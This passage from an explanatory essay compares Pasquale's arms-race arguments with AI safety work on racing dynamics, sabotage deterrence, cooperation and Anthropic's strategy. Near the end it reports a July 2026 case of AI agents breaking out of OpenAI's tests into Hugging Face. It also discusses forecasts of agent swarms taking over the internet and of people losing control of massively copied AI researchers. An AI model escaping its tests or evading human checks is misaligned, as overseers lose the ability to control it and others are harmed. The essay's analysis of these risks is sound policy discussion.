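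That exception supports Amodei's case for export controls. It gives much less support to deregulation, since safety rules for AI models don't affect how fast China learns to make chips. Even if AI begins to speed up its own development, the country with more computing power would be better placed to benefit. Much of the disagreement over whether a lead can last is therefore about hardware.

### Whether rivalry justifies weaker rules

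The United States and China compete over AI, but they may not be in an arms race in Pasquale's sense. Scharre told Luisa Rodriguez of the podcast *80,000 Hours* that AI accounts for roughly 1% of the US defence budget. He sees an "adoption competition", in which the military that is best organised to use the technology gains the advantage. The 1% figure excludes the far larger sums that private companies spend. If Scharre is right about adoption, a military can spend heavily on AI and still fall behind, and it may benefit more from testing that gives commanders good reason to trust a system than from rushing to deploy it.

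A real rivalry does not by itself justify weaker safety rules. Suppose a rule delays a country's AI by *d* months, each month of lead is worth *v*, and a share *k* of any speed-up leaks to the rival. If the rule can be expected to prevent harm *L*, scrapping it is worthwhile only if *d*(1 − *k*)*v* is greater than *L*. With a delay of 2 months, a value of 5 per month and an *L* of 6, scrapping the rule gains 10 if nothing leaks, which outweighs the harm. If half the speed-up leaks, it gains only 5, and the country should keep the rule.

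*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), by Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, disputes each part of the case for scrapping rules. Abiri first argues that leads in AI don't last, and notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months. That figure comes from a leaderboard on which users compare chatbots' answers, so it may understate differences on harder tasks.

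Second, Abiri argues that good regulation often speeds up innovation. Much of the research on this concerns environmental rules, and one review Abiri cites found that these rules generally have small effects on competitiveness. That suggests *d* may be low, but it doesn't show that safety rules help AI companies innovate faster.

The third argument is about *L*. Abiri says that deregulation makes a country less secure, at first by helping adversaries spread disinformation and later by giving more people the means to make biological weapons. In the long run, it could also lead states to deploy systems they can't control. These harms would affect the deregulating country as well as its rival. Defense Secretary Hegseth makes the opposite judgment for military AI, saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The existence of a rival can't establish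 which of these risks is larger.

People who want to win the competition can also support regulation. In 2025, Amodei opposed the ten-year moratorium on state laws and asked for a federal rule requiring AI companies to disclose how they test for dangers. Export controls are regulation too, and they reduce American chip makers' sales. Even in the Action Plan, the White House called for screening orders of synthetic DNA and evaluating advanced models for national security risks.

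Some rules would still prevent too little harm to justify the delay they cause. If fifty states each required a different report on the same model, for example, the paperwork could cause real delay and prevent little harm. But that duplication would be worth removing even without competition from China.

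## How AI safety arguments about racing compare

Pasquale fears that arms races waste money and end in violence or domination. Researchers in AI safety, who study how to keep powerful AI from causing disasters, also worry that developers who compete to be first may skimp on precautions until one of them loses control of what it has built. They call this competitive pressure "racing dynamics."

### A race in which the winner sets the risk

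*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the argument mathematically. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, regardless of the losers' precautions.

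A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if the winning AI causes a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity, or how much it minds losing. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and enmity is 0.8. If the leader's safety is *s*, the follower can overtake by cutting its own safety to just under *s* − 0.2, which gives it a payoff of about *s* − 0.2. If it lets the leader win, its payoff is *s*(1 − 0.8), or 0.2*s*. The leader can take precautions only up to the point where these payoffs are equal, at *s* = 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The follower then gets 0.05 either way and has no reason to overtake.

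Even though both teams want to avoid a disaster, the chance of one is 75%. The leader's safety is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so either halving the enmity to 0.4 or doubling the lead would double safety to 0.5.

Extra teams usually raise the chance of disaster because they narrow the gap between the best team and the next. If each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 0.6, and enmity stays at 0.8, the average chance of disaster is 75% with two teams and 87.5% with five. Knowing about capabilities also adds to the danger. With two teams, the chance would fall to 62.5% if neither knew any team's capability, including its own.

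That result seems to count against arms control, which depends on each side checking the other, though an inspector might confirm that a rival takes precautions without revealing how advanced its work is. Armstrong and colleagues also point out that secrecy can make it harder to build trust, which is one of their main remedies.

Nobody has measured safety or enmity on these scales, so the 75% is not a forecast. The model also assumes that precautions always slow a team down and that the contest ends when the first AI is built. If Arbel and Tokson are right that the AI race has no finish line, a team that falls behind can catch up later and has less reason to take risks now.

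The harm in this model differs from the waste that Pasquale describes. One team wins, and the danger comes from the precautions it skipped. An AI project whose lead no enemy could cancel out would pass the test Pasquale set in 2019, but it could still end in a disaster that hurts the winner too. His third law covers this danger only if "zero-sum arms races" includes any competition that can leave every side worse off.

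### How talk of a race adds to the danger

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) considered the risks of both race rhetoric and an actual race. They warned that developers could cut corners on safety and governance, and that conflict could become more likely. They also looked for ways to describe AI development that would encourage collaboration.

The model shows how rhetoric could do this. If a leader is 0.2 ahead but believes it is only 0.1 ahead, it will cut its safety from 0.25 to 0.125. Rhetoric that makes defeat seem unbearable raises enmity, also leading teams to cut safety. Pasquale's claim that predicting an arms race can help cause one applies more strongly here than in the earlier payoff example, because each team adjusts its precautions to its beliefs about its rival.

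An article in Transformer, based partly on later work by Ó hÉigeartaigh, argues that Washington has misread China's plans. China's main blueprint for AI doesn't mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. The Chinese government has also made no concerted move to centralise computing power, which a state-led push for AGI would require. Some heads of Chinese AI companies do say they want to build AGI, so the evidence is stronger for the government's priorities than for those of the country as a whole.

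The article also gives one person's account of how talk of a race in one country can weaken caution in another. The White House published its AI Action Plan during a 2025 AI conference in Shanghai. A Chinese participant said that the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

A person can accept this argument without expecting AI to escape human control. In a commentary on military AI, the Washington think tank CNAS (2019) dismissed fears of a robot uprising but warned that the perception of a race would make countries rush unsafe systems into use.

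### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose that states restrain one another by threatening sabotage. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Schmidt used to run Google. Wang had published his "AI War" advertisement less than two months earlier.

"Superintelligence Strategy" considers a state whose rival is close to building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. The rival could lose control of it and endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate everyone else, so the threatened state has a reason to stop the project first. It could begin with spying, then secretly corrupt the training, then attack the data centre's cooling or power supply, and as a last resort bomb the site. A government that expects this response has less reason to make a bid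 for dominance. The paper calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

Hendrycks and colleagues think a voluntary pause would fail, because armies want the abilities that would trigger it and nobody could verify compliance. They also reject an American crash programme to build superintelligence, since China could see the site by satellite and would not wait for the result. They believe rivalry makes officials accept risks they would otherwise refuse. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that leaders in an AI race might accept a risk of 10% or more.

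*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists several precedents for sabotage, including the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's, and American attacks on North Korea's. But these were attempts to stop a programme already under way, and North Korea got the bomb anyway, so they are weak evidence that two great powers could deter each other for years. The paper says stability would require each side to see what the other is doing and be able to sabotage it.

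*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that deterrence has an advantage over racing because it would slow both sides, but that it also risks military escalation. If developers learned to protect their projects against hackers and insiders, missiles would be the only threat left.

Both Pasquale and Hendrycks's group want a world in which no state is supreme. Pasquale calls for "genuine multipolarity", and the group calls its plan the "Multipolar Strategy". But Pasquale wants the biggest military spenders to cut back, while the group calls AI-enabled weapons increasingly essential for military strength and wants more drones made domestically. Its plan could therefore prevent a race to superintelligence and still intensify the arms race that Pasquale's third law is meant to slow. Secret sabotage also conflicts with his fourth law, since software that damages a rival's training run is useful partly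 because nobody can tell who sent it.

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from Perry World House, argues that traditional arms control, Pasquale's preferred remedy, is ill-suited to AGI. It suggests new arrangements such as an "AI cartel", which would separate military from civilian uses.

### Cooperation as a stag hunt

Babic and Wong (2026) argue in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* that American and Chinese leaders have misunderstood which game they are playing. They compare AI to Rousseau's parable of the stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but each can catch a rabbit alone. The best choice is to hunt the stag if everyone expects the others to join in, but if trust fails, everyone settles for rabbits.

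In Babic and Wong's stag hunt, the stag is partly the gains from trade in AI and partly the avoidance of shared mistakes, such as overestimating a rival's threat or using AI recklessly in a conflict. They argue that more than one country can benefit from AI, because anyone can run the models that DeepSeek releases openly. This is true of models but less true of military advantage, since two armies can use the same software but can't both be ahead of each other.

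The safety argument gives a better reason to expect a stag hunt. In the earlier payoff example, building left each state 5 better off whatever the other did. Now suppose the states are building advanced AI, and the risk of losing control lowers each state's payoff by 6 on average if one builds and by 8 if both do. A then does best by copying B. If B holds back, A gets 0 by holding back and 5 − 6 = −1 by building. If B builds, A gets −15 − 6 = −21 by holding back and −10 − 8 = −18 by building.

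This removes a weakness in Pasquale's case. Waste gives two states a reason to stop together, but it doesn't stop either from building alone. Loss of control would hurt a state that builds even if its rival had held back. Holding back still requires a lot of trust, since with these numbers A should do so only if it thinks B is more than 75% likely to do the same. And leaders who dismiss the risk will leave the 6 and the 8 out of their calculations and keep building.

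Babic and Wong want to create trust through multilateral institutions that can settle disputes, with a larger role for middle-sized powers. Armstrong and colleagues suggest sharing discoveries or merging teams into joint projects. Merging would make Pasquale uneasy, because a single joint project would put a great deal of power in a few hands, and he told Joseph that he wants a more democratic economy in which diverse AI developers can take part.

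### Whether a careful developer should try to be first

Safety advocates disagree about whether a careful company should race. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares went on sale to the public, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories say that Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself, "yet races to build it first", and conclude that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to the center's newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

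The organisers accuse Anthropic of promoting self-improving AI to investors as an advantage. Constantin (2026) reports in *'Not a safe AI company'* that they also object to Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promises to pause on its own if its models became too dangerous. The signatories do not share an alternative. They include leaders of PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to speed AI up. The statement shows that distrust of Anthropic's claim to be the safe company is widespread, but not that the signatories agree on who, if anyone, should lead.

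Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the company's strategy as a "race to the top" in an October reply to Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the reply. Anthropic hopes to raise standards across the industry by showing that a company can build AI responsibly, which Amodei says works far better when the company is at the frontier. He points to choices that cost the company money, including its support for a California safety law and strict safeguards against biological weapons. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he adds a more basic reason, which is that the size of the risk depends on how people build AI, and many developers can build it.

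Armstrong's model helps explain why a company would hesitate to slow down alone. Suppose the leader in the two-team example insisted on a safety of 0.5 instead of 0.25. The follower could win with a safety just under 0.3, which would give it an expected payoff of about 0.3. It would get only 0.1 if it let the leader win, so it would overtake. The leader's caution would therefore not make the outcome safer unless it had a larger lead or less hostile rivals.

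But a new company that tries to lead can also shrink the leads, because each extra team at the frontier narrows the average gap. In CA23 (2026), *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a pseudonymous writer describes Anthropic's plan as racing to build the most capable AI it can control, then using its lead to research how to keep AI under control. The writer grants that Anthropic has probably improved its competitors' safety practices, but expects its lead to be less than a month. If that is right, the case for racing depends almost entirely on Anthropic's influence over other companies and lawmakers.

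That influence has had mixed results. In September, Amodei called for the industry to improve its models more slowly, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed within hours, according to Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*. On 29 September, six American companies signed a White House accord on safety practices, but Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, describe its commitments as voluntary. However, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all once banned military uses of their AI and had gradually reversed course since 2024.

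Pasquale wrote his book before Anthropic existed, but his objection to military supremacy, that it is "not a generalizable principle", also applies to AI companies. Every developer can think it is the careful one, and they can't all be first. He usually proposes a rule that binds all competitors at once. With such a rule, a careful company wouldn't have to choose between racing and falling behind, at least within one country.

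### A person who can check every action

Pasquale differs most from AI safety researchers over autonomous AI. He told Joseph that "we never get truly autonomous AI" in the future he wants, because every system must have responsible people who can check any action it takes. He expects some researchers pursuing AGI to object, because they see AIs as "mind children" who will grow up to have free will. On this view, engineers shouldn't answer for what their robots do, just as parents don't answer for their grown children's crimes. Pasquale replies that there is "a world of difference" between simulating a human will and having one.

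That is a good reason to hold engineers responsible, but it doesn't make their systems controllable. A program that only simulates the pursuit of a goal can still break into a computer. Many safety researchers would agree with Pasquale that people must stay in charge, but they worry that developers may build systems nobody can check, whatever the law requires.

AI agents don't need free will to do harm. In July 2026, agents broke out of OpenAI's tests and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

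The July intrusion supports Pasquale's demand for people who can check an AI's actions. It also shows that his demand for a named owner is not enough, because OpenAI was plainly answerable for the agents and its controls still did not stop them in time. The incident does not show that people could not stop such agents with better controls, or that competition caused the failure. Trent reports that Amodei went much further in his September essay, warning that a similar swarm could take over the internet within six to twelve months. The intrusion is only partial evidence for that forecast.

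Faster AI progress would leave people less time for safety checks. Mowshowitz lists Calvin's criticisms, one of which is that Claude now "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI development tasks and Amodei regards this as ordinary business. If such help doubled the speed at which models improve, they would improve as much during a two-month safety review as they previously did in four months.

A company whose AI speeds up its research might also turn a small lead into a large one, which is one of the main reasons to want to be first. But it might not pull away if its rivals sped up just as much. The 26% figure doesn't show that Anthropic has cut its precautions, or that its AI can do research without people.

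Pasquale's rule would have its greatest effect on research done without people. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an AI researcher that works at 100 times human speed, copied 10,000 times. Together the copies would do the work of a million people, and no staff could check each action. Hendrycks and colleagues think people would probably lose control of such a process with existing safeguards. Taken literally, Pasquale's rule would forbid it, although he arrived at the rule by thinking about responsibility. A looser version might let people check a sample of the work and leave the rest to other AI systems, but then somebody would have to check those systems too.
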